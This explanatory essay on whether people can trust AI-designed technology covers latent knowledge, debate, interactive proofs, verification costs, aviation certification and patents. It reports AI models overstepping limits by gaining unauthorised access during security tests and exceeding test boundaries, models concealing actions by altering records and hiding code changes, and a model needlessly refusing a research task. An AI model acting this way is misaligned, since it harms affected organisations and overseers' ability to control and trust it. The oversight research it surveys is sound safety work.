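"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. In one of them, a convincing fake replaces the diamond, but the video looks perfect. The system predicted that video correctly, so its calculations must somewhere reflect that the diamond is gone. The paper calls such information latent knowledge.

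The owners could add a second part to the system, a "reporter" that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on cases in which people are sure of the answer. But training could produce either a "direct translator", which puts what the system has worked out into human terms, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer that a person who watched the video would believe.

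| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | "No" | "No" |
| A convincing fake replaces it | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The training cases are all like the first two rows, where the reporters give the same answers, so training does not favor the honest one. If the people who supply the answers make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher than the honest reporter because it copies the mistake.

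Christiano and colleagues tried several remedies and looked for a way each could fail. In one remedy, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then says what really happened. This exposes a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an extremely thorough observer. That reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human knows.

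Another remedy is for AI assistants to first teach people as much science as possible. But training a network may be a cheaper way to acquire knowledge than doing science that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might cost far more to train. A battery company would face the same choice between a system that only designs cells and a more expensive one that can also explain them.

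The researchers were looking for the worst case, and they didn't claim that the problem was insoluble. They also considered having people avoid systems that choose plans nobody can follow, but if those systems work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build one anyway.

In the battery example, engineers might ask whether a crushed cell would give off gas that could harm a rescue crew. They could check the system's answers about familiar cells. A reporter that had learned to say what engineers believe would pass every check, then call the new cell harmless because the engineers had no reason to suspect it. This could happen even if the system had no harmful goal.

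### Christiano's reply

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, also published in June 2022, Paul Christiano nevertheless rejected much of Yudkowsky's argument. He thought it was probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, to claim that people couldn't check a powerful system's proposals. He wrote that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field of research and development, so people should be able to evaluate a lot of research they could not have produced.

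Christiano also thought Yudkowsky conflated two claims. He agreed that people must get things right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing useful before it, since they can provoke deception in weaker systems and study it there. And he thought it quite possible that AI systems would build most of their scientific knowledge through reasoning and inquiry that people would recognise.

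The two men disagree less than this suggests. In the same post, Christiano listed difficulties that he takes seriously. One is that a system might tamper with sensors in ways people could not recognise even after a very long examination. Another is that some bad actions, like the problem in the battery's tenth winter, have no consequences people can see for many years.

Recent work supports Christiano where good measurements exist. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for the same task. People could judge the methods without trusting the agents, because public benchmarks measured the faults,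 and the methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark that the agents had not used.

But Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because an objective score could decide whether a fix worked. They contrast these faults with tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge, where a flawed human judgement could let an error through. The battery raises both kinds of question, because engineers can measure how much energy a cell holds but have no benchmark for harms they haven't thought of.

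### Designers without aims

Yudkowsky's fourth premise applies only to a system that has aims and understands its situation. Urania has no aims and does not understand its situation, so physicists who distrust one of its detectors need to worry about gaps in the simulator and the score, but not about a designer trying to fool them. The battery's designer, by contrast, directs its own experiments, which makes it an agent, meaning a system that acts in the world in pursuit of goals.

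In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose doing science with a "Scientist AI" instead of an agent. It would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. A world model would generate theories about what causes what, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues would also use the system as a guardrail around AI agents. The manufacturer could have an agent design the battery, then ask the Scientist AI how likely the battery is to hurt somebody.

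If this works, it would remove the motive for deception, which is a large gain. It would not by itself solve the problem of the vault, because a reporter can learn to repeat human beliefs without having any goal. The theories might also be as hard to follow as the battery's. And a company that can earn more from an agent may not settle for a system that only answers questions.

### How present systems behave

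Whether to fear a dishonest designer depends partly on how often AI systems act against people's wishes. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about future ones.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which versions of Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that the tests were simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so people were already relying on one AI system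 to examine the conduct of others.

When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked. Failing to notice that the targets were real therefore does not fully explain the models' behavior. But Anthropic also found that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done.

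Other reports followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world effects. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 exceeded the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

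These incidents show models pursuing a task beyond the limits people had set, but they are weak evidence of secret aims. For the battery, they suggest that a system is more likely to treat a safety requirement as an obstacle to reaching five times the energy than to set out to harm customers.

There is evidence that AI models sometimes conceal what they have done. Case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026 include models that altered records, hid a change to some code and mislabelled a transcript. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey also cites attempts to cover up disallowed actions as one reason for his team's current work.

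### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text faithfully recorded how the model reached its answer, examiners could check it for bad intentions.

Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning omits something that mattered. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a result in which models trained to reason still left out such hints in roughly 40% of cases. It suggests that this happens because models carry out many calculations in parallel, while a text can present only one step after another, so the text can include at best a selection of those calculations.

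A model's written reasoning is sometimes invented. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic traced the calculations inside an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found it making up plausible steps towards an answer it had already been given. Boppana and colleagues found in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) that a model may keep writing out reasoning long after it has settled on its answer.

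Other results are more encouraging. A study described in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that three reasoning models were much more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, though it tested only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. This should help the battery's examiners, since a model is unlikely to invent a new theory of charge without writing anything down.

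That advantage may be shrinking. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning internally, examiners who read only the text will miss more of that reasoning.

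Lindsey therefore wants to inspect the internal activations directly. His team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks but now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Both teams still expect to learn useful things from looking inside neural networks, but the manufacturer shouldn't plan on a complete account of what its designer was thinking.

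### What would weaken the case for refusal

The most useful result would be a method for getting true answers from a system to questions its examiners can't answer themselves. There are early signs that this is possible. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then used simple statistical probes to read the models' internal activations. The best probe recovered 89% of the ability to tell true from false that was lost when the models answered untruthfully.

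*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's internal states with its written reasoning as both develop. When the reasoning was faithful, the two developed more similarly, particularly near the end. An examiner might therefore be able to spot an unfaithful explanation without knowing the right answer.

A stronger test would widen the gap between designer and examiner step by step. One group of researchers could train a model on facts about materials that a second group doesn't know, and train it to misreport some of them. The second group would develop its probe using only easy questions, then try it on hard ones. If the probe stayed accurate as the questions moved further beyond what the second group could check, the manufacturer would have some reason to believe an answer about the gas. If the probe got less accurate at every step,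 refusal would look wiser. Even a good result would apply only to lies that researchers had planted. A model that learned to deceive on its own might represent the truth in a way the probe could not read.

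## Whether checking a design is easier than inventing it

An engineer who could check every important claim about the battery herself would not need to know whether its designer was honest. People who hope to rely on tests, proofs or AI-assisted research usually believe that checking a design takes much less skill and effort than inventing it. Those who would refuse the battery tend to reply that this is true for checking how much energy the cell holds, but not for checking the ways it could hurt someone. Views on what could replace understanding differ more on this question than on any other.

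### Factors, friends and certificates

A person can find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 91 by trying 2, 3 and 5, which fail, and then 7, which works because 91 = 7 × 13. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, considers the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check the two factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible. Computer scientists call something like "7 × 13" a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets anyone confirm an answer quickly.

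The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives another example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. To check a list of 300 names, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible group, and there are far too many to try.

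P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can efficiently check a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally describes it as whether everything that is efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable.

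Most computer scientists think that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find, but the question was still open in early December 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that such calculations may be much weaker than what ordinary computers do, so the result doesn't settle P versus NP. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97% to 95% after the two companies refuted a stronger conjecture about how slow the search for solutions must be, then put it at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

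Even a proof that P and NP differ would be of little help to the battery manufacturer. NP contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The proof would show that some of those problems are hard to solve, but not that a battery design can be checked quickly.

AI may also be narrowing the practical gap in difficulty between inventing a design and checking it. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow asks what people could do if P equalled NP that they can't already do by other means, apart from breaking codes. If AI systems make designs easy to find, checking them could become the bottleneck, as laboratory testing already has for many scientists.

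### Claims that something never happens

A list of 300 names can prove that a group of 300 mutual friends exists, but nobody knows of comparably short evidence that could always prove that no such group exists. The claim that a material is safe is also a claim that something does not exist, in this case a harmful effect. No list of healthy patients can prove that claim, though one patient whom the material has clearly poisoned is enough to refute it.

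Some claims that something never happens have short proofs, like the air tank proof, where a few assumptions described everything that mattered. But a claim that a material is harmless covers every body it might enter and every substance it might mix with. As Dickson objected, nobody has a model complete enough to base such a proof on.

### Leike's case for the checker

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made the best-known case for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). He proposed that AI systems should do most of the research on making AI safe while people concentrated on evaluating it. He argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. For example, spectators can see who is winning a football match even if they could never play in it, shoppers can compare phones without being able to build one, and employers can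 judge their employees' work in a fraction of the time it takes to do it.

Leike's most detailed evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper for it typically takes more than 1,000 hours, and four reviewers spend perhaps a total of 12 hours on it. When the conference sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees made the same decision on 77% of them. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree on 62.5%. The higher rate of agreement shows that the reviewers were responding to something in the papers, but not that their decisions were right.

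Leike also listed exceptions, several of which resemble the battery. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what is in them without laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor products. Code that might be malicious is hard to review if nobody dares to run it, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He also discussed a hypothetical AI system that designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body but can't explain them. People would have to run trials, which would not detect very slow side effects. He wrote that people would then be no better at evaluating drugs than the system was at generating them.

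His answer was to reject work that lacks adequate evidence, even if the system happens to be right. This may be workable in AI safety research, where researchers can choose another approach, but a manufacturer might have to give up the battery.

### Wentworth's case for the hidden flaw

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that checking a design is not generally easier than inventing it, because buyers can't see flaws they don't know to look for. His example was a popular portable air conditioner with a single hose. It uses air from the room to carry heat out of the window, and warm air from outside then leaks into the house to replace it. The area in front of the machine gets cool, so customers are satisfied. The model he looked at averaged 4.7 out of 5 stars, and he found no review that mentioned the leak.

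Paul Christiano thought that Wentworth had exaggerated the problem, and at first estimated that the single hose reduced efficiency by 25 to 30%. After a long exchange, the two settled on a best estimate of about 40%. Wentworth also tested his machine when it was about 31 °C outside. It cooled a room to 20 °C with one hose and to about 19 °C with two. So the flaw was real, but customers were not badly deceived. Still, two capable people needed hours of research, a thermodynamic argument and an experiment to evaluate a household appliance whose physics is well understood.

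Wentworth also gave a mathematical example. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. Christiano replied that a customer doesn't have to judge every program, and can send back any that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a clearer one. This is a good reply when clearer designs are available. The manufacturer could reject a battery with eleven unexplained layers and ask for the best one its engineers can show is safe, though that one might hold only twice as much energy as present cells.

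Wentworth answered that a supplier with bad intentions would look for designs that seem clear but aren't. Christiano responded that people would then only need someone to point out the trick, since a security flaw in a program is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it. He asked for examples of flaws that are hard to recognise even after someone points them out, and Wentworth said he would not expect to have noticed such flaws.

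Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, extended the argument to almost every object in his house, expecting that close research would reveal a flaw he would have paid to avoid. One reader replied that research into popular products more often reveals clever features the buyer had not noticed. Neither had researched a random sample of objects, which would be slow but possible.

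Leike is right about the battery cell's capacity, which a technician can measure in an afternoon. But Wentworth is right about the gas from a crushed cell, because the engineers would have to think of crushing a cell before they could see the problem.

### What different discoveries cost to check

HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says that researchers there and elsewhere designed it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind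 of cryptography.

The attack relies on a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version of the scheme, it reduces the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic published code that runs the attack. To check it, a sceptic can create a new secret key, give the program only the public information and see whether it recovers the key. The sceptic doesn't need to repeat the search or understand the symmetry. The attack is still too slow to run on larger keys, so people have to rely on a calculation of how long it would take.

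Claude's other main result was much harder to check. It is an attack on AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data, weakened to seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack is between 200 and 800 times as fast as the best earlier one, but nobody can run it, because the attacker would first need 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice encrypted with the same key. People therefore had to check the argument, which took longer than inventing the attack. Claude found the attack in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They spent much of this time learning the cryptography, so experts would probably have been quicker.

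A new drug takes far longer to check than to design. Rentosertib, the AI-designed drug for lung scarring, has already spent much longer in human trials than it took to design, and ingenuity can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for 52 weeks.

Some effects of a product can't be checked before people use it. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, in the hope of preventing miscarriages. A controlled trial published in 1953 found that it didn't work, but could not have revealed the drug's worst effect. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and his colleagues in Boston reported on eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer. The mothers of seven had taken the drug during pregnancy, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer. Once doctors suspected the drug, 40 families were enough to reveal the link, but a trial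 would have had to follow the children for about 15 years to find it.

These differences probably also affect what AI systems become good at. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A company can score thousands of simulated battery cells a day on how much energy they hold, but it can't score any on how well they work in their tenth winter. Its AI system would therefore improve fastest at the property that is easiest to check.

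### How a weak checker can question a strong prover

A checker can use an interactive proof instead of just reading a certificate. The checker asks a more powerful prover a series of questions, some chosen at random. If the claim is false, the prover almost always contradicts itself. This can work even for claims that something never happens.

Suppose a cell fails only when it is both hot and damp. Let *x* be 1 if the cell is hot and 0 if it isn't, and let *y* be 1 if it is damp and 0 if it isn't. Then *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* is 1 if the cell fails and 0 otherwise. The sum of *f* over the four combinations of *x* and *y* is the number of combinations that fail, which is 1. A dishonest prover claims that the sum is 0.

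1. The checker asks for a formula in *x* alone that already adds up both values of *y*. The true answer is *x*, because *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1) = *x*. But the values of this formula at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie. The prover has to send a different straight line, such as 2*x* − 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0.
2. The checker picks a random number, say 10, and puts it in place of *x*. The prover's line gives 19, so the prover must now defend the claim that *f*(10, 0) + *f*(10, 1) = 19. The true total is 10.
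3. The checker asks for a formula in *y* for *f*(10, *y*). The true answer is 10*y*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to only 10. The prover has to lie again, perhaps with 17*y* + 1, whose values add up to 19.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 4. The prover's formula gives 69. The checker works out *f*(10, 4) alone, gets 40 and rejects the claim.

A false claim from the prover goes undetected only if the checker's random number falls where the false line crosses the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks from a million numbers, the chance is at most one in a million each time. With 30 conditions there are more than a billion combinations, so the prover would have to do an enormous amount of work. For a formula of this simple kind, the checker would need only 30 short exchanges and one calculation of its own.

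Fortnow and three colleagues devised this method around 1990. Adi Shamir soon extended it to every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This result, written IP = PSPACE, means that a checker with little computing power can question a prover with unlimited power and learn the right answer with near certainty, without trusting anything the prover says.

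The checker does need the formula, however, because it calculates *f* itself in the last step. For the battery, the formula would have to come from the AI system's own theory, so an interactive proof, like a machine-checked one, could not show that the theory was true.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version of this idea for questions that have no formula. In *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie when the two systems are equally capable.

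A debate can cover an argument much too long for the judge to read. One system divides its case into two parts, and its opponent chooses the part to dispute. The first system divides that part again, and so on. After 20 rounds the full argument could have about a million pieces, but the judge needs to read only one. If the case is false, an honest opponent can lead the judge to a piece that is plainly wrong. Irving and his colleagues showed that, with perfect play, a judge who can check only short arguments could in theory settle any question in PSPACE.

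The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a program as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the picture. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When two competing programs took turns choosing the pixels, one of them arguing for the right digit, it was right 88.9% of the time.

Perfect play is a demanding assumption, because an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. A calculation can likewise show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. If an odd number *p* is prime, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91, which is 7 × 13, is not prime.

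Suppose two systems debate whether a 1,000-digit composite number is prime. The dishonest debater says that none of the smaller half of the possible divisors divides it, and that none of the larger half does either. The honest debater has done the remainder test, which shows that at least one of these statements is false but not which one. It therefore has to guess which to dispute, and will probably have to guess again in every later round.

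Leike replied that the honest debater could explain the remainder test to the judge, who could accept it as evidence. He conceded that other tasks may have no such test, leaving a system with a reliable "intuition" it can't justify. The battery's designer might have such an intuition about the fourth layer.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its case into smaller claims. The estimator only has to give each claim a probability, not find the false one. The prover then picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, an estimator that doesn't know where the divisor is can give each half an even chance. The prover can gain by disputing this only if it knows which half contains the divisor, and finding that out is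 just as hard for the prover.

Brown-Cohen and his colleagues proved that an honest debater can win in this way without far more computing power than its opponent. The proof applies only to stable arguments, in which small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. A safety case that depends on a thousand steps all being correct may not qualify, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in each step can add up to a large error in the conclusion.

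### Experiments with judges

Debate's guarantees apply to ideal players, so someone has to test how it works with real ones. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that nobody really knew how well such methods worked and that he wanted to build prototypes.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and his colleagues published an influential experiment in which two copies of a language model argued for different answers to a question about a short story. Both debaters had read the story and could quote from it. The judge had not read it but could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, which suggests that the debater arguing for the right answer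 had an advantage.

The judges in this experiment lacked only information. They could have answered the questions easily if they had read the story, and a genuine quotation was often enough to show which answer was right. The battery engineer, however, could read everything the system had written about her cell and still not understand it.

Zachary Kenton and his colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate more widely in the same year, on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic as well as reading. A weaker model judged the arguments of stronger ones. Debate led to better judgements than "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong. When the debaters had read a text that the judge lacked, debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone. On the other tasks, the debaters had greater ability but no extra information, which is closer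 to the engineer's situation, and the advantage over an unaided judge was small or inconsistent.

In a 2025 study, Salman Rahman and his colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. People judged the claims after hearing from either two opposing AI advisers or one. Debate made them 10 percentage points more accurate than a single adviser did. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and about 5 for people who were sceptical of mainstream science.

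Also in 2025, Joshua Engels and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated how oversight gets worse as the gap in ability widens. They had language models compete as overseers and opponents in four games and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger side would win about 10 of every 11 ordinary games, they estimated that oversight would succeed in 51.7% of debates but only 10% of attempts to catch a hidden back door in a program. The games are simple, and the figures may not carry over to real projects. But the back-door game is most like the battery, since both require the checker to find a fault whose position only the designer might know.

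### AI systems as checkers

People may not be able to do enough checking even where they are good at it. Anthropic reports that in the months after the first cryptographic results, its researchers spent most of their time verifying what Claude had found. It expects this shortage of human checkers to spread through academic cryptography. The obvious remedy is to have AI systems check one another's work.

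AI checkers are already useful for finding faults. Leike describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws in a piece of writing than they did alone, though the model was no better than a person at the task. This help is fairly safe to accept, because people can confirm each flaw. If an AI checker predicts that a crushed cell gives off poison, the factory can crush one behind glass and measure the gas.

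An AI system's approval is much weaker evidence, because people can't confirm it in the same way. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work. The models preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI system that both designed and graded batteries might likewise prefer its own designs to better ones.

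AI checkers can also reject good ideas. One of the Claude agents working on HAWK dismissed the idea behind the attack as infeasible, and the attack was developed only because a second agent kept working on the idea. In the AES project, Claude at first refused to look for a better attack because it believed none existed. A manufacturer that accepted every rejection would lose some good batteries, although that usually does less harm than selling a bad one.

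Having several AI systems check a design helps less if they make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers did. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of dangerous faults, and half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share. At least 5% of dangerous faults will then get past all three, compared with 0.1% if their mistakes were independent. Adding a hundred more checkers with the same blind spot would not reduce the 5%.

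AI systems may share blind spots because they learn from much the same books, papers and websites, so an error in the literature can reach all of them. Companies also train them in similar ways, sometimes using one model's output to train another. A 2025 study by Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and their colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

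The manufacturer could measure some of this overlap by hiding known faults in a set of designs and recording which ones each checker missed. It could also use the overlap in what the checkers find to estimate how many unknown faults remain. Suppose one checker finds 20 real faults in a design, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second checker found half of the faults that the first one found. If it also found half of all the faults, there are about 30 in total. The two have found 25 between them, so about five remain. But this estimate assumes that the checkers work independently. If they tend to find and miss the same faults, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. For example, if both had found the same 20 faults, the estimate would be zero.

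## Who would certify, repair and answer for the technology

After the checkers finish with the battery, a public authority may have to approve it, mechanics will have to deal with broken cells, and somebody will have to pay if one burns a house down. Carter expects institutions like these to hold up discoveries that nobody can interpret. Some would be less of an obstacle than he suggests. Drug regulators already approve medicines without a known mechanism, and US patent law doesn't require inventors to know why their inventions work. The missing explanation would cause more trouble after approval, when a cell fails or the factory has to change something.

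### Patents

In 1896 Arthur Grant patented a rubber tyre for carriages. Two wires running through the rubber held it in a metal channel with sloping sides. Almost everybody came to use it, and the patent's owners sued a company that had copied it. They disagreed about why the tyre worked. The owners said that it tipped in its channel when something struck it from the side, then settled back into place. The other company called this movement a myth and added that Grant had known nothing about it.

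In the US Supreme Court's *Diamond Rubber Company of New York v. Consolidated Rubber Tire Company* (1911), Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that an inventor need not "understand or be able to state the scientific principles underlying his invention". The inventor must still describe the invention clearly enough for skilled people to make and use it, a requirement that lawyers call enablement. McKenna doubted that Grant, the inventor in the case, really lacked this understanding, so the decision may not have depended on the point, but later courts have repeated the rule. The battery's building instructions should meet the enablement requirement, since a competent factory can follow them.

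Patent examiners can still ask for evidence that an invention works. In the 1980s Joseph Newman applied for a patent on a machine that he said gave out more energy than it took in. The National Bureau of Standards tested the machine and measured less power coming out than going in. In 1989 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal of a patent.

Without a theory, the manufacturer would probably get a narrower patent. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the drug company Amgen, which had described 26 antibodies but claimed every antibody that did the same job in the same way. The court held that anyone who claims a whole class must enable people to make all of it. The battery manufacturer has one recipe and can't predict what a fourth layer four atoms thick would do, so it could hardly claim all the variants.

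A chemist who later worked out why the fourth layer matters could not patent that explanation either. The US Supreme Court held in *De Forest Radio Co. v. Gen. Elec. Co.* (1931) that a scientific explanation of a known device is not patentable. Patents therefore encourage companies to publish recipes but give them little reason to pay for research into why the recipes work.

The application might also fail because no human invented the battery. On 26 November 2025, the US patent office withdrew its earlier guidance on AI and stated that one standard applies to all inventions, whether or not AI helped (USPTO, 2025). An inventor must be a human who conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) explains that the office treats AI tools like laboratory equipment. The earlier guidance had borrowed a test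 that courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors. According to Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), that test now applies only among humans, so when a lone engineer has used AI, examiners ask only whether the engineer conceived the invention.

The manufacturer set only the goal of five times the energy, and the AI system chose the eleven layers. AIPPI, an international association for intellectual property, reads the guidance to mean that such a design has no inventor unless a person forms the required idea of every feature in the claim. The engineer might argue that she did so when she studied the recipe and built the first cell. But people don't normally become inventors by learning about a finished design, and it is unclear whether courts would make an exception for a machine's design. If the manufacturer can't get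 a patent, it has a strong reason to keep the recipe secret, and then outsiders wouldn't even have the instructions.

### Aircraft

Aviation regulators require engineers to grade each function of an aircraft by how much harm its failure could do, from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The engineers must then write requirements and trace each one through the design to a test.

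Suppose an aircraft carries the new battery, and the crew must get a warning within two seconds if a cell reaches 60 °C. Engineers turn this into one requirement for the sensor and another for the software, which has to check each reading and switch on a light if it is 60 °C or higher. A programmer writes a few lines of code for this. Testers check those lines, then the whole program, then the complete warning system, each against its own requirement. Engineers draw the process as a V, with requirements down the left side and tests up the right. They also trace each line of code back to a requirement. If a line serves none, somebody has to remove or justify it, because it might do something nobody asked for.

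A neural network breaks this chain in the middle. Engineers can require it to recognise a runway in a camera image and can test whether it does, but they can't match its millions of numbers to parts of the requirement. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on a partial replacement called learning assurance. The developer must show that the training data are correct and cover the conditions of use, that the network performs well on data it has not seen, and that it stays reliable in all foreseeable conditions. *CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and Daedalean, draws the process as a W because learning assurance adds data preparation, training and an independent check of both to the middle of the V.

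EASA did not consider this enough for the most dangerous uses. Under the 2024 guidance, it would at first refuse learned components at levels A and B, and accept those trained on unlabelled data only at level D. It also wanted explanations to suit the people who need them. A pilot needs a short explanation in time to act on it, while an accident investigator needs a detailed one and a recording of what the system did.

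The battery poses much the same problem for certification. Testers can measure whether a cell stays below 60 °C, but engineers can't tell which layer keeps it cool, or whether that layer also does something the requirements don't cover. Learning assurance would not help, because a cell has no training data to inspect.

The AI system that designed the cell might not need its own approval. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that AI tools may not need to qualify if people fully and independently verify their outputs. If people rely on an output without such a check, the tool has to qualify to a level that matches the risk. A laboratory can verify how much energy the cell holds, but if the AI system's prediction is the only evidence that the cell will survive ten winters, the system would have to qualify.

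These ideas are not yet binding rules. EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not responded to them by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released broader draft guidance, which covers systems that learn by trial and error and operations with no human present.

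### Starting with a few users

An authority that can't fully judge a product in advance can let a few people use it under close supervision. Utah began such a trial on 5 October 2026, when an AI system from Nolla Health started prescribing treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photographs of their faces and check in every week. The company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand and sends the state monthly reports, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

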